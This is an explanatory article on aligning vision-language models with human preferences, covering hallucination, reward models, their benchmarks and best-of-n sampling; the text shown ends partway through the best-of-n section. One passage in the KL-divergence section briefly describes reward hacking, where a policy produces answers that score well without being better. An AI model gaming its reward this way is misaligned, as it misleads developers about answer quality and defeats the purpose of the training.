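# Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning for aligning vision-language models with human preferences

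## What it means to align a vision-language model with human preferences

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes images or video together with text and answers in text, such as a caption, a reply to a question about a photograph, or a summary of a chart. A VLM gets most of its abilities from training on large collections of images and text. After this training, people would still reject many of its answers because they describe things the image does not show or miss what the user asked for. Aligning the model with human preferences means shifting its answers towards those that people like better. Best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning are two ways to do this, and both depend on a reward model, a separate model that scores answers.

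### Three parts, trained in stages

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes the usual design. A vision encoder turns each patch of the image into a vector. A small neural network, the projector, then maps each vector into the space that the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. The language model takes in the projected patches and the question as one sequence. It then writes its answer one token at a time, as an ordinary language model does, and each token depends on the image, the question and the tokens already written.

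In this arrangement, the model can predict the next word from patterns that the language model learned from text, without relying on the image, and that guess is often good enough. When Alibaba's Qwen team assembled training data for Qwen3-VL, a family of open VLMs, it discarded visual mathematics problems that one of its models could solve without the picture (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

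The design became common with LLaVA, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built from the image encoder of CLIP (a model that matches pictures with captions), a language model called Vicuna, and a single matrix as the projector. They began by freezing the encoder and the language model and training only the projector, on 595,000 images with captions, so that the image vectors landed where the language model could use them. Then they trained the projector and the language model together on 158,000 demonstrations: conversations about an image, detailed descriptions, and questions that call for reasoning. This is supervised fine-tuning. It raises the probability that the model assigns to the demonstrated answer $a$, given the image $I$ and the prompt $x$:

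$$p(a \mid I, x) = \prod_i p(a_i \mid I, x, a_{<i})$$

where $a_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $a_{<i}$ the tokens before it.

*Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses this procedure, which it calls the standard LLaVA recipe. Large models use a longer version. Qwen3-VL's developers trained the projector alone on 67 billion tokens and the whole model on about 2.1 trillion, then fine-tuned it on some 1.2 million demonstrations, transferred skills from stronger models, and finished with reinforcement learning. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a similar sequence, with 16.81 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning and only 6 million of reinforcement learning. A stage that small presumably teaches the model few new facts and mostly changes which of its possible answers it gives.

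### What imitation leaves behind

*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) includes a photograph of a motorcycle parked at the side of a road, with no one riding it. When asked the gender of the person riding it, LLaVA said the rider was a woman, and a version with better fine-tuning data said the rider was a man.

This is a visual hallucination, a statement in an answer that the image does not support. Here the question presupposed a rider, and both models answered as if there were one. Other hallucinations come from resemblance. In an example from *RoVRM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024), a VLM mistook mangosteens for pitaya. LLaVA also confirmed that a fridge held strawberry yogurt when it held yogurt and, separately, strawberries. For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct a VLM's answers phrase by phrase. On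 average, a corrected answer had 64 words and between two and three corrections. Wrong objects made up 41 percent of the corrections, wrong positions 20 percent and wrong numbers 17 percent. Most of the rest concerned attributes and actions.

Part of the problem comes from the demonstrations. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's demonstrations from captions and the coordinates of labelled objects. It was told to write as if it were looking at the images, though it never saw them. Captions from the web are also noisy, and Yu and colleagues point out that even routine image processing can do harm. A random crop may remove an object that the accompanying text mentions, so the model learns to describe things that are not in the image.

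Better demonstrations help, and Yu and colleagues reduced hallucination by fine-tuning on questions with human-written answers. But imitation may mislead a model even if every demonstration is true, because the person or model writing the demonstration has no information about what the VLM can make out in the image. If the demonstration names the brand on a distant bottle and the encoder cannot resolve the label, fine-tuning still rewards the model for producing a brand name. Sun and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches models to guess. Fine-tuning also never shows the model an answer marked as bad, so the model gets little information about where acceptable answers end, which is the explanation Yu and colleagues favour. The Qwen team reports a related problem in a much newer model, where fine-tuning left strong but false expectations about counting objects and reading clocks,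 and the team used reinforcement learning to undo them.

People also reject answers for reasons that have little to do with hallucination. In *MM-Instruct*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked LLaVA-1.5, the successor to LLaVA, to write an Instagram post about a picture of a red vintage car. The model described the scene as a caption would and added hashtags. It got some facts wrong, but the larger problem was that the text didn't read like something a person would post.

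### Preferences, rewards and the shared aim

Human judgments enter alignment mostly as preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same image and prompt with a label that marks the better one. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to choose the more helpful one only if neither had any. Comparing two answers is easier for people than writing a perfect one, but Yu and colleagues found that annotators often cannot agree on a ranking when two long answers each have merits and flaws. A reward model learns from many such pairs to assign a number $r(I, x, y)$, the reward, to any answer $y$.

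The model being aligned is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. It is written $\pi(y \mid I, x)$, the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to image $I$ and prompt $x$. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, 2025) defines the state at each step as the image, the prompt and the tokens so far, and the action as the choice of the next token. The base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before alignment, usually just after supervised fine-tuning.

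Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from there. It is an average, over the answers that the new policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid I, x)}\right]$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two policies behave identically. Suppose the base policy replies "No one is riding it" to the motorcycle question one time in twenty, and the aligned policy always gives that reply. The divergence on this question is then $\ln 20$, about 3 nats.

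Both techniques aim at a policy with high expected reward and low divergence. Sun and colleagues write the aim for a VLM in this form, averaged over a collection of images and prompts:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(I, x, y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. The model had nearly all of its abilities before alignment, and a large change may damage them. The reward model also only approximates human judgment, and a policy that moves far enough from the original tends to produce answers that score well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking.

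Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers from a policy, normally the base policy, and returns the one with the highest reward. It doesn't change the model's weights, and *n* limits how far the returned answers can drift from the base policy's usual answers.

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning has the policy answer many prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and updates the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually subtracts a divergence penalty from the reward.

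### Preference is not correctness

An answer is correct if it matches something known, such as the number of chairs, the right option in a multiple-choice test, or the time on a clock. A preference shows only which of two answers people like better. Nguyen and colleagues see preferences as mainly useful where correctness is hard to define, as with the style of a caption. The request for an Instagram post is a clear example, since it could have no answer key.

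Developers increasingly treat training for correctness and training for human preferences as different jobs. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-VL on mathematics, puzzles and locating objects with rewards that a rule or a program can check, and ran another stage of reinforcement learning with broader goals. One of these was alignment with human preferences on open-ended requests, which the team defines as helpfulness, factual accuracy and suitable style. Preference and correctness are not the same, but they overlap by design, since the Qwen team includes factual accuracy in its definition and Sun and colleagues put honesty first in their instructions.

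Another of Sun and colleagues' examples shows the gap, perhaps unintentionally. The model has to say where a photograph was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on a slogan in the picture welcoming visitors to Houston, Texas. Before reinforcement learning, the model replied in one short sentence that it was the Houston airport. Afterwards, it placed the scene in the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and added that a large sign gave the airport's name. Sun and colleagues present the longer answer as more helpful, and many users would probably agree. But the slogan names only the city, and Houston has more than one airport, so the extra detail looks like a guess. Sun and colleagues also warn that people and automated judges may favour wordy answers, even though wordy answers from VLMs tend to contain more hallucinations.

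The gap also appears when whole models are compared. In *WildVision*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) ran a public site where users discussed an image with two anonymous models and voted for the better reply, then converted the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess. In May 2024 the open model CogVLM was rated 1016 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 1002, a difference that predicted a 52 percent chance of CogVLM winning a vote between them. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with known answers, CogVLM scored 32.1 and Haiku 50.2. Some of this discrepancy reflects subject matter, since visitors asked about games and films more than about college courses, but a developer who saw only the votes would have judged the two models about equal.

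### How researchers measure the answers

Six benchmarks recur in research on aligning VLMs, and most use an AI judge. The exception is *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which scores a description by matching its nouns against human annotations of the image.

| Benchmark | Test material | What it measures | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench, Sun and colleagues | 96 questions, each about one image | Hallucination rate; informativeness | GPT-4, with a human answer for comparison |
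| Object HalBench, as in Yu and colleagues | Detailed descriptions of photographs from the COCO collection | Share of answers with a hallucinated object; share of object mentions that are hallucinated | Human object labels, plus a GPT model that helps detect hallucinated objects |
| AMBER, Wang and colleagues | 1,004 images, with the prompt "Describe this image." | Hallucination rate; object coverage | Word matching against human annotations |
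| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), Liu and colleagues | 60 questions about 24 images | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail | GPT-4 |
| WildVision-Bench, Lu and colleagues | 500 prompts from real users | Preference over answers by Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
| MM-Instruct, Liu and colleagues | 33 instructions with 3 images each | Share of comparisons won against another model | GPT-4V |

AMBER's hallucination rate needs to be read together with its coverage score. The hallucination rate is the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image, and coverage is the share of annotated objects that a description mentions. Suppose annotators listed ten objects in an image, and a description names four objects, one of which is not there. The description counts as hallucinated, and its coverage is three out of ten. A model can lower its hallucination rate by describing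 less, for example by answering only "A motorcycle.", which contains no error but almost no information. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) criticizes the common practice of reporting hallucination alone for this reason, and adds that Object HalBench scores are noisy. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) therefore pairs each hallucination score with a measure of how much the answer covers. Both Object HalBench and AMBER are still used, for instance in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026).

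LLaVA-Bench reports the VLM's score as a percentage of a reference answer's score, with GPT-4 rating each answer from 1 to 10. A text-only GPT-4 writes the reference answer from a written description of the image, so scores above 100 are possible.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust AI judges. MMHal-Bench gives GPT-4 a human-written answer and the names of the objects in the image, but not the image itself, and GPT-4 infers from these whether the VLM hallucinated. Sun and colleagues found that its judgments of two models agreed with human ones in 94 percent of cases. Yu and colleagues found the written information too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably, and had people detect them instead. For preferences, Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4V with the votes on their site. It picked the same winner about 78 percent of the time when the voter had chosen one, but agreement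 fell to 57 percent when ties and "both are bad" were included. Human experts agreed with the site's users 72.5 percent of the time on a sample of 100 votes, so an AI judge that often disagrees with the voters is not necessarily worse than a human one. Sun and colleagues recommend using MMHal-Bench and LLaVA-Bench together, because a short or evasive answer can score well on MMHal-Bench.

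## Reward models that judge answers about images

Developers nearly always use a VLM as the base for a reward model that judges answers about images, because checking those answers requires access to the image. A scalar reward model outputs a single number, while a generative one writes its judgment as text, often with reasons.

### Turning a VLM into a scorer

When a VLM processes an image, a prompt and an answer, the last layer of its language model produces a long vector, called the hidden state, for each token. Normally, an output layer converts the latest hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to select the next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace this output layer with a much smaller one, the reward head, which converts a hidden state into one number. They usually use the hidden state of the answer's last token because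 it can contain information from the image, the prompt and the whole answer.

The reward head starts with arbitrary weights, so its first scores mean nothing until training on preference pairs. Let $x$ stand for the image and the prompt together, $y_w$ for the answer people preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer $y_w$:

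$$p(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Elo ratings turn a difference between two ratings into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training lowers the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

In the earlier question about the motorcycle's rider, the preferred answer is "No one is riding it" and the other is "The rider is a woman." If a partly trained model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The predicted probability that people prefer the first answer is then $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.69, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or 0.37. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. If training later widens the original gap to 3, the loss falls to about 0.05. The slope of the loss with respect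 to the gap is $\sigma(\text{gap}) - 1$, which is −0.31 for the correctly ordered pair and −0.69 for the swapped one, so the training signal is strongest for pairs that the model still has in the wrong order.

Adding 10 to both scores makes them 11.2 and 10.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and the loss don't change. Training therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, and the added constant can differ between prompts. As Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, this means a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning across prompts. This does little harm in best-of-*n* sampling, which compares answers to a single prompt, or in reinforcement learning, where a constant raises the expected reward of every policy equally and doesn't change which one is best. But it would mislead a developer who wanted to withhold every answer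 that scored below some threshold. Doubling the scores, unlike adding a constant, changes the loss, and in the reinforcement learning objective it has the same effect as halving the penalty $\beta$.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed this recipe closely in *Skywork-VL Reward*. They replaced the output layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM with seven billion parameters, and froze its image encoder, so training changed only the projector, the language model and the reward head. They had about 190,000 pairs, about 70 percent of them with images. Most came from public collections, two of which relied on AI judges. Around 50,000 were comparisons, made by human annotators for the company, of worked solutions in mathematics and science. Training began with the pairs that had images and added text-only pairs later. They dropped pairs whose answers were nearly tied, because the loss always pushes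 the two scores apart.

They also repaired weak pairs. When a provisional reward model gave the preferred answer a low score, or scored both answers nearly alike, GPT-4o wrote a new preferred answer. This sharpens the contrast, but GPT-4o then accounts for many of the better answers and few of the worse ones, and the loss rewards any feature that separates the two groups, including prose style. Li, Fan and colleagues saw an extreme case of this when they trained a scorer to prefer human captions to a VLM's captions of the same images. The scorer chose correctly in only 36 percent of the pairs in *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test by Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025), where guessing gets about 50 percent.

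Skywork-VL Reward matched the label on 73.1 percent of the 1,250 difficult pairs in *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024). The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted to act as a judge, matched it on 48.0 percent.

### Judges that write before they score

A VLM can judge answers without any new layer. In the simplest version, a developer gives it the image, the question and two answers and asks which answer is better. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2025) score a single answer in *VL-GENRM* by asking the model whether the answer is correct and using the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the reward. Other developers have the model write a critique first, hoping that describing an answer's faults will make the score more accurate.

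Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MM-RLHF* with unusually good data. They selected about 30,000 questions from 10 million, covering photographs, charts, mathematics, video and safety, and collected answers from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL-72B. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers to each question, and wrote down their reasons. If all the answers were equally poor, the annotators supplied a correct one, and if all were equally good, they added errors to make a worse one, so that ties also gave usable pairs. The whole process produced more than 120,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

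The reward model built on these data keeps its ordinary output layer and has a reward head as well. The output layer learns to write a critique $c$ of an answer, through the same next-token training as in supervised fine-tuning. The reward head learns to score the answer and its critique together, with the Bradley–Terry loss. The total is the sum of the two:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log \pi(c_t \mid x, y, c_{<t}) \; - \; \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w, c_w) - r(x, y_l, c_l)\big)$$

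The annotators' notes were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them into fuller critiques, under instructions to add no new claims about the image. During training, the reward head scores answers using these critiques, because the model's own would be poor at first. After training, the model writes its own critique, and the head uses it to score the answer.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues held back 170 pairs for testing. Under their strict measure, the model gets credit for a question only if it orders all of that question's answer pairs correctly.

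| Version of the MM-RLHF reward model | Pairs ordered correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head only, no critiques | 75% | 50% |
| Critiques learned from the annotators' terse notes | 79% | 57% |
| Critiques learned from the expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| The same, with human critiques supplied at test time | 93% | 87% |

The last row shows that the reward head is nearly always right when given a good critique, so most of the remaining error comes from the critiques the model writes. Sampling several critiques and averaging the scores slightly lowered accuracy, because an occasional bad critique skewed the average.

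These gains were measured on only about fifty questions, though, so the rise from 50 to 67 percent amounts to eight or nine of them. The questions also come from the same collection as the training data. On VL-RewardBench, which other people built, the model scored only 50.15 percent. That was better than several open models with ten times as many parameters, but Skywork-VL Reward did far better with data that machines had largely labelled. Careful human annotation evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will work well on pairs collected by other people. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute the poor score of LLaVA-Critic, an earlier generative judge, on their own test to overfitting, and the same explanation would fit their model's result on VL-RewardBench.

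It is still unclear whether judges should generally write out their assessments. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, describe generative judges as readable but slow and somewhat random, and say they tend to favour answers by their position in the prompt. Scalar models are fast, but a low score doesn't show whether the answer misread the image or reasoned badly. As a compromise, their own model uses 21 criteria, such as object counting, geometry and privacy. For each question it selects the three most relevant criteria, scores the answer on each, and adds the scores using weights that also depend on the question. It reached 73.1 percent on VL-RewardBench in a single pass, level with Skywork-VL Reward, so the readable breakdown did not make it less accurate than that model.

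Few studies compare the two designs on the same underlying model. In one by Li, Fan and colleagues, a Qwen3-VL model that wrote out its verdict scored 64.6 percent, against 59.9 percent for a small scoring layer on top of the same model, but the scoring layer had not been trained on human preference labels. Results also depend on how the model is asked to judge. Li, Wei and colleagues found that LLaVA-Critic scored 52.9 percent on VL-RewardBench when it graded answers separately and 47.4 percent when it compared two answers directly, although direct comparison worked better on reasoning questions.

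### Why visual preference data are scarce

Text reward models can be trained on many large preference datasets. Visual preference datasets exist too, but good ones are expensive to build. MM-RLHF's annotators spent more than eight minutes, on average, on each question that called for a long answer, and Yasunaga and colleagues offered their experts $250 an hour. Annotators also often disagree. In Yasunaga and colleagues' pilot, three people agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61 percent of the time. New instructions to focus on major errors and omissions raised agreement to 75 percent.

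AI labels are cheaper, but Zhang, Miao and colleagues consider the method circular, since a good judge needs good data and producing that data takes a VLM that already handles images well. The VLM's errors also carry over to the reward model. If a VLM invents a bicycle while describing a street and the description enters the training data with the wrong label, the reward model learns to accept mentions of bicycles that aren't in the image. Chen, Huang and colleagues give some idea of how noisy the existing data are. They pooled 414,000 pairs from seven public collections and asked three large VLMs to judge each pair again. The researchers dropped the 22 percent of pairs on which the three models disagreed with each other or with the original label.

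Several groups bring in outside information. Zhang, Miao and colleagues run an object detector over the image, and if an answer mentions a lion that the detector doesn't find, they keep it as a confirmed bad answer. Li, Fan and colleagues take captions from the web and introduce errors, for example by changing "red" to "blue" in "two brown horses beside a red fence". The original counts as the better answer, and because only one word differs, a reward model can't use length or style to tell the two apart. A program makes 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds.

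Text preferences are another source of training data. RoVRM uses them to prepare a reward model for visual data, and *MSRL* (2026) does most of a generative judge's reinforcement learning on text, so the judge needs much less visual data afterwards.

### Merging a text reward model into a VLM

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) went further in *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging*, using arithmetic to combine the weights of a VLM with those of a text reward model, without any training.

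Merging can work only because the VLM, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and the text reward model, Tulu-2.5-RM, were both built from the language model Llama-3.1-8B. One set of developers trained it further to handle images, and another trained it further to score text. Each weight in the original language model therefore has a counterpart in both later models. The merged model takes its image encoder and projector from the VLM and its reward head from the text reward model. The layers in between exist in both models and are merged.

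The plainest way is a weighted average of the two values of each weight. A better one, task arithmetic, starts from what each model learned after the split. Write $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the ancestor's weights. The changes are

$$\tau_{\text{VLM}} = \theta_{\text{VLM}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}, \qquad \tau_{\text{RM}} = \theta_{\text{RM}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$$

and the merged weights add both changes to the ancestor:

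$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,(\tau_{\text{VLM}} + \tau_{\text{RM}})$$

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the ancestor, 0.56 in the VLM and 0.42 in the reward model. The changes are +0.06 and −0.08. The merged weight is 0.48 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.49 with $\lambda = 0.5$, which is the average of the two models' weights. Plain averaging therefore keeps only half of each change, which may be why it did worse. Two refinements, TIES and DARE, discard many of the changes before adding the rest, so that the two sets interfere less. TIES keeps the largest changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges those that remain.

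Li, Lin and colleagues tested the merged models on VL-RewardBench. They also tested how well the models picked the best of eight VLM answers to each question in TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench, overall | TextVQA, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| The VLM, prompted as a judge | 42.9 | 46.4 |
| The text reward model, without the image | 38.9 | 42.6 |
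| The VLM describes the image, the text reward model scores | 43.8 | 43.2 |
| Merged by plain averaging | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| Merged by TIES | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| Merged by DARE and task arithmetic | 59.7 | 58.8 |

Every merged model beats chance on both tests, while neither parent does on either. The best merged model also outscored the 90-billion-parameter version of the VLM, which scores 56.2 on VL-RewardBench. Removing the image lowers the DARE and task arithmetic model's score to 44.5 on VL-RewardBench and 36.2 on TextVQA. Merging achieved very little on the standard questions of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the college-level test MMMU. When selecting answers there, the same model scored 30.3 percent with the image and 32.1 percent without it, compared with 29.2 percent for random choice.

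The method needs no preference data for training, but Li, Lin and colleagues used 400 examples from RLAIF-V, a collection of AI-labelled pairs, to choose $\lambda$ and the share of changes to keep. The best settings differed from one test to another. They merged only Llama models, because they found no suitable reward model in the Qwen family, and they didn't try reinforcement learning against a merged model. At 59.7 percent, the merged model also scores well below Skywork-VL Reward. Merging is probably most useful to a developer who has a text reward model from the right family and no budget for visual data.

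### How researchers test reward models

A test for reward models consists of preference pairs with labels that people have checked, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the right answer higher. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) names VL-RewardBench, Multimodal RewardBench and MM-RLHF's 170 pairs as the three main tests of reward models for VLMs.

To make VL-RewardBench hard, Li, Wei and colleagues had four small VLMs judge pairs of answers from existing collections, three times each with the answers in random order, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. Human reviewers then removed pairs that had wrong labels or poor images or differed only in style, which left 932. The other 318 pairs in the benchmark are worked solutions to problems from MMMU-Pro and a visual mathematics test. GPT-4o proposed the labels for these pairs, and people checked them. Hallucination accounts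 for 60 percent of the benchmark, so Li, Wei and colleagues recommend the macro average, the mean of the accuracies on general requests, hallucination and reasoning.

Many judges score below 50 percent because the filter selects pairs in which the worse answer looks better to a VLM. In late 2024 Gemini 1.5 Pro had a macro average of 62.5 and Qwen2-VL-72B one of 43.0, while on randomly drawn pairs Gemini models scored above 95. The filter also accounts for part of Li, Wei and colleagues' finding that judges make more mistakes about what an image contains than about reasoning, because only the hallucination and general pairs went through it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was wrong on 67.9 percent of the pairs about whether an object is present, while judges on average were wrong on 41.8 percent of the reasoning pairs.

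Multimodal RewardBench is broader, with 5,211 triplets of a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They cover general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. For each knowledge and mathematics question, a single VLM generated ten answers, and Yasunaga and colleagues paired one that reached the right result with one that didn't. Experts checked the reasoning in the answers with the right result and rejected 40 percent of them because it was flawed. In February 2025 the best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72 percent overall. Both were weak at deciding whether a meme was hateful, where no judge exceeded 61 percent, and Gemini was slightly worse at judging code than memes. The meme collection's licence kept those 500 pairs out of the public release, so later scores cover only the other 4,711 and are slightly higher,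 with GPT-4o's rising from 71.5 to 72.8 percent.

In April 2026, Yang, Ma and colleagues compared many judges in *You Only Judge Once*. Their own reward model, which scores several answers at once, set a new high on VL-RewardBench.

| Judge | Kind | VL-RewardBench, macro average | Multimodal RewardBench | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General VLM | 62.4 | 71.5 | Li, Wei and colleagues; Yasunaga and colleagues |
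| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General VLM | 62.5 | 72.0 | the same |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General VLM | 68.6 | 78.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General VLM | 70.5 | 82.4 | Yang and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | General VLM | 75.0 | 64.6 | Yang and colleagues |
| Skywork-VL Reward | Scalar | 69.0 | 74.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| R1-Reward | Generative | 71.4 | 82.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Yang and colleagues' model | Scalar | 82.2 | 73.2 | Yang and colleagues |
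| Scoring layer trained on damaged captions | Scalar | 64.9 | 73.3 | Li, Fan and colleagues |

The general VLMs in the table date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions may well do better. A judge that writes its own grading criteria reached 93 percent in March 2026 on just the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, according to *Rationale Matters* (2026).

The two tests rank the judges differently. GPT-5 comes second on VL-RewardBench and last on Multimodal RewardBench, while the top model on VL-RewardBench is in the middle on Multimodal RewardBench. Overlap with training data may account for some of this. Many of the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench come from public collections, including RLAIF-V, which was also used to train Skywork-VL Reward. That model's best category is hallucination, at 80 percent. Unless its developers removed the shared pairs from the training data, that figure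 is probably too high.

### From choosing between two to choosing among many

Li, Wei and colleagues found that a reward model's score on VL-RewardBench predicted how much it helped in best-of-*n* sampling. They had two small VLMs write eight answers to each MMMU-Pro question and six generative judges select among them. The judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench correlated with the improvement at $r = 0.946$ for Qwen2-VL-7B and $r = 0.914$ for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7 to 52.5 percent.

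The correlation comes from only six judges, and the two measurements aren't independent. Some of VL-RewardBench's reasoning pairs come from MMMU-Pro, and a judge that can solve the problems itself will do well on both. The correlation may therefore reflect the judges' general ability as much as any skill at judging.

Two years later, Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relation among their scoring layers, whose benchmark accuracy didn't predict the gain from selection in either direction. They drew 16 answers per prompt from Qwen3-VL models for captions, mathematics, college-level questions and a set of especially hard questions about photographs. On the hard questions, a scorer built on a 2-billion-parameter model beat one built on an 8-billion-parameter model by 3.6 points, though the larger one judged better in the benchmarks. On mathematics and college-level questions, taking the most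 common answer beat both. The two studies are compatible if a benchmark can separate a weak judge from a strong one but can't rank judges of similar strength, which is usually what a developer choosing among good reward models needs to do.

One reason for the mismatch is that a reward model returns the best of *n* answers only if it ranks that answer above all *n* − 1 others. As *RMGAP* (2026) notes for text models, one wrong ranking is enough to fail. If each comparison were correct 80 percent of the time, independently of the rest, the best answer would win 51 percent of the time among four answers and 21 percent among eight. In practice the loss is smaller, because errors are correlated and the second-best answer is often nearly as good. But scorers with similar accuracy on pairs can still differ in how well they find the best answer. Yang and colleagues trained two scorers on the same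 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model, and the one with the higher accuracy on both VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench was about nine points worse at finding the best of four answers about images.

Another reason is that the pairs in a benchmark differ from the answers a policy produces. Many benchmark pairs compare answers from two different models, or a good answer with one that contains a planted error. In best-of-*n* sampling, all the candidates come from one model, so they tend to share its tendencies and weaknesses. The gap is wider for video because answers in two existing benchmarks average 104 and 133 tokens, while *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) uses answers with written-out reasoning that average 1,143 tokens.

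Li, Fan and colleagues tested this explanation. They had a policy write captions and answers, used automatic checks to separate the correct ones from the wrong ones, and retrained the scoring layer on 3,462 pairs of correct and wrong outputs. The share of selected captions that mentioned an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the policy's default captions, whereas the earlier scorers had brought no improvement. Yet accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell to 61.5 percent, from 66.9 and 68.2 percent for the scorers trained on damaged captions, so a developer choosing by the benchmark would have discarded the more useful model. However, the same object check supplied the training labels and measured the result, so the experiment shows that the captions mentioned fewer absent objects, not necessarily that they were better overall.

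Benchmark accuracy is an even less reliable guide to how a reward model will perform in reinforcement learning, because pairwise accuracy records only which answer scores higher, while the policy's updates depend on the size of the rewards. Two reward models might each misjudge one pair in a hundred, but one scores the bad answer 0.1 higher and the other scores it 10 higher. They are equally accurate, but a policy trained against the second is strongly rewarded for producing answers of the bad kind. Li, Fan and colleagues point to experiments with text models in which reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. They advise developers to test a reward model on samples from the policy they intend to align. This test closely matches how the reward model is used in best-of-*n* sampling from a fixed policy, but it covers only the start of reinforcement learning,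 because training changes the answers that the reward model has to judge.

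## Best-of-n sampling: choosing among several answers

Best-of-*n* sampling uses the reward model at the moment a VLM answers a request, which makes it the simpler of the two techniques.

### The procedure and what it needs

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which also proposes a softer version that sometimes returns a lower-scoring answer, gives the standard procedure in three steps. For an image and prompt $x$:

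1. Draw $n$ answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ independently from the policy.
2. Compute the reward $r(x, y_i)$ of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest reward.

If all *n* answers are the same, the reward model has nothing to choose between. The sampling temperature $T$ controls how much they differ. Before picking each token, the VLM divides its score for every token in the vocabulary by $T$ and converts the results into probabilities. As $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), so all *n* answers are identical. At $T = 1$, it samples from the probabilities it learned in training. Li, Fan and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for their Qwen3-VL policies, and Usman, Ayub and colleagues (2026), in *VisConf*, used 0.7 for three small VLMs. Both groups also excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Even so, Usman and colleagues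 warn that repeated sampling often repeats the same line of reasoning, so 32 samples may contain far fewer than 32 different attempts.

At least one of the answers also has to be good. If the policy gives a good answer with probability $p$, the chance that *n* samples include one is $1 - (1-p)^n$. The base policy in the motorcycle example replied "No one is riding it" one time in twenty. The chance of getting that reply at least once is 19 percent with four samples, 56 percent with sixteen and 96 percent with sixty-four. If the policy never gives the right reply because the encoder can't resolve the motorcycle, taking more samples won't help.

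Finally, the reward model has to rank the good answer first. If it gives the highest score to "The rider is a woman", best-of-n sampling will select that reply whenever it appears, and drawing more samples makes this error more likely.

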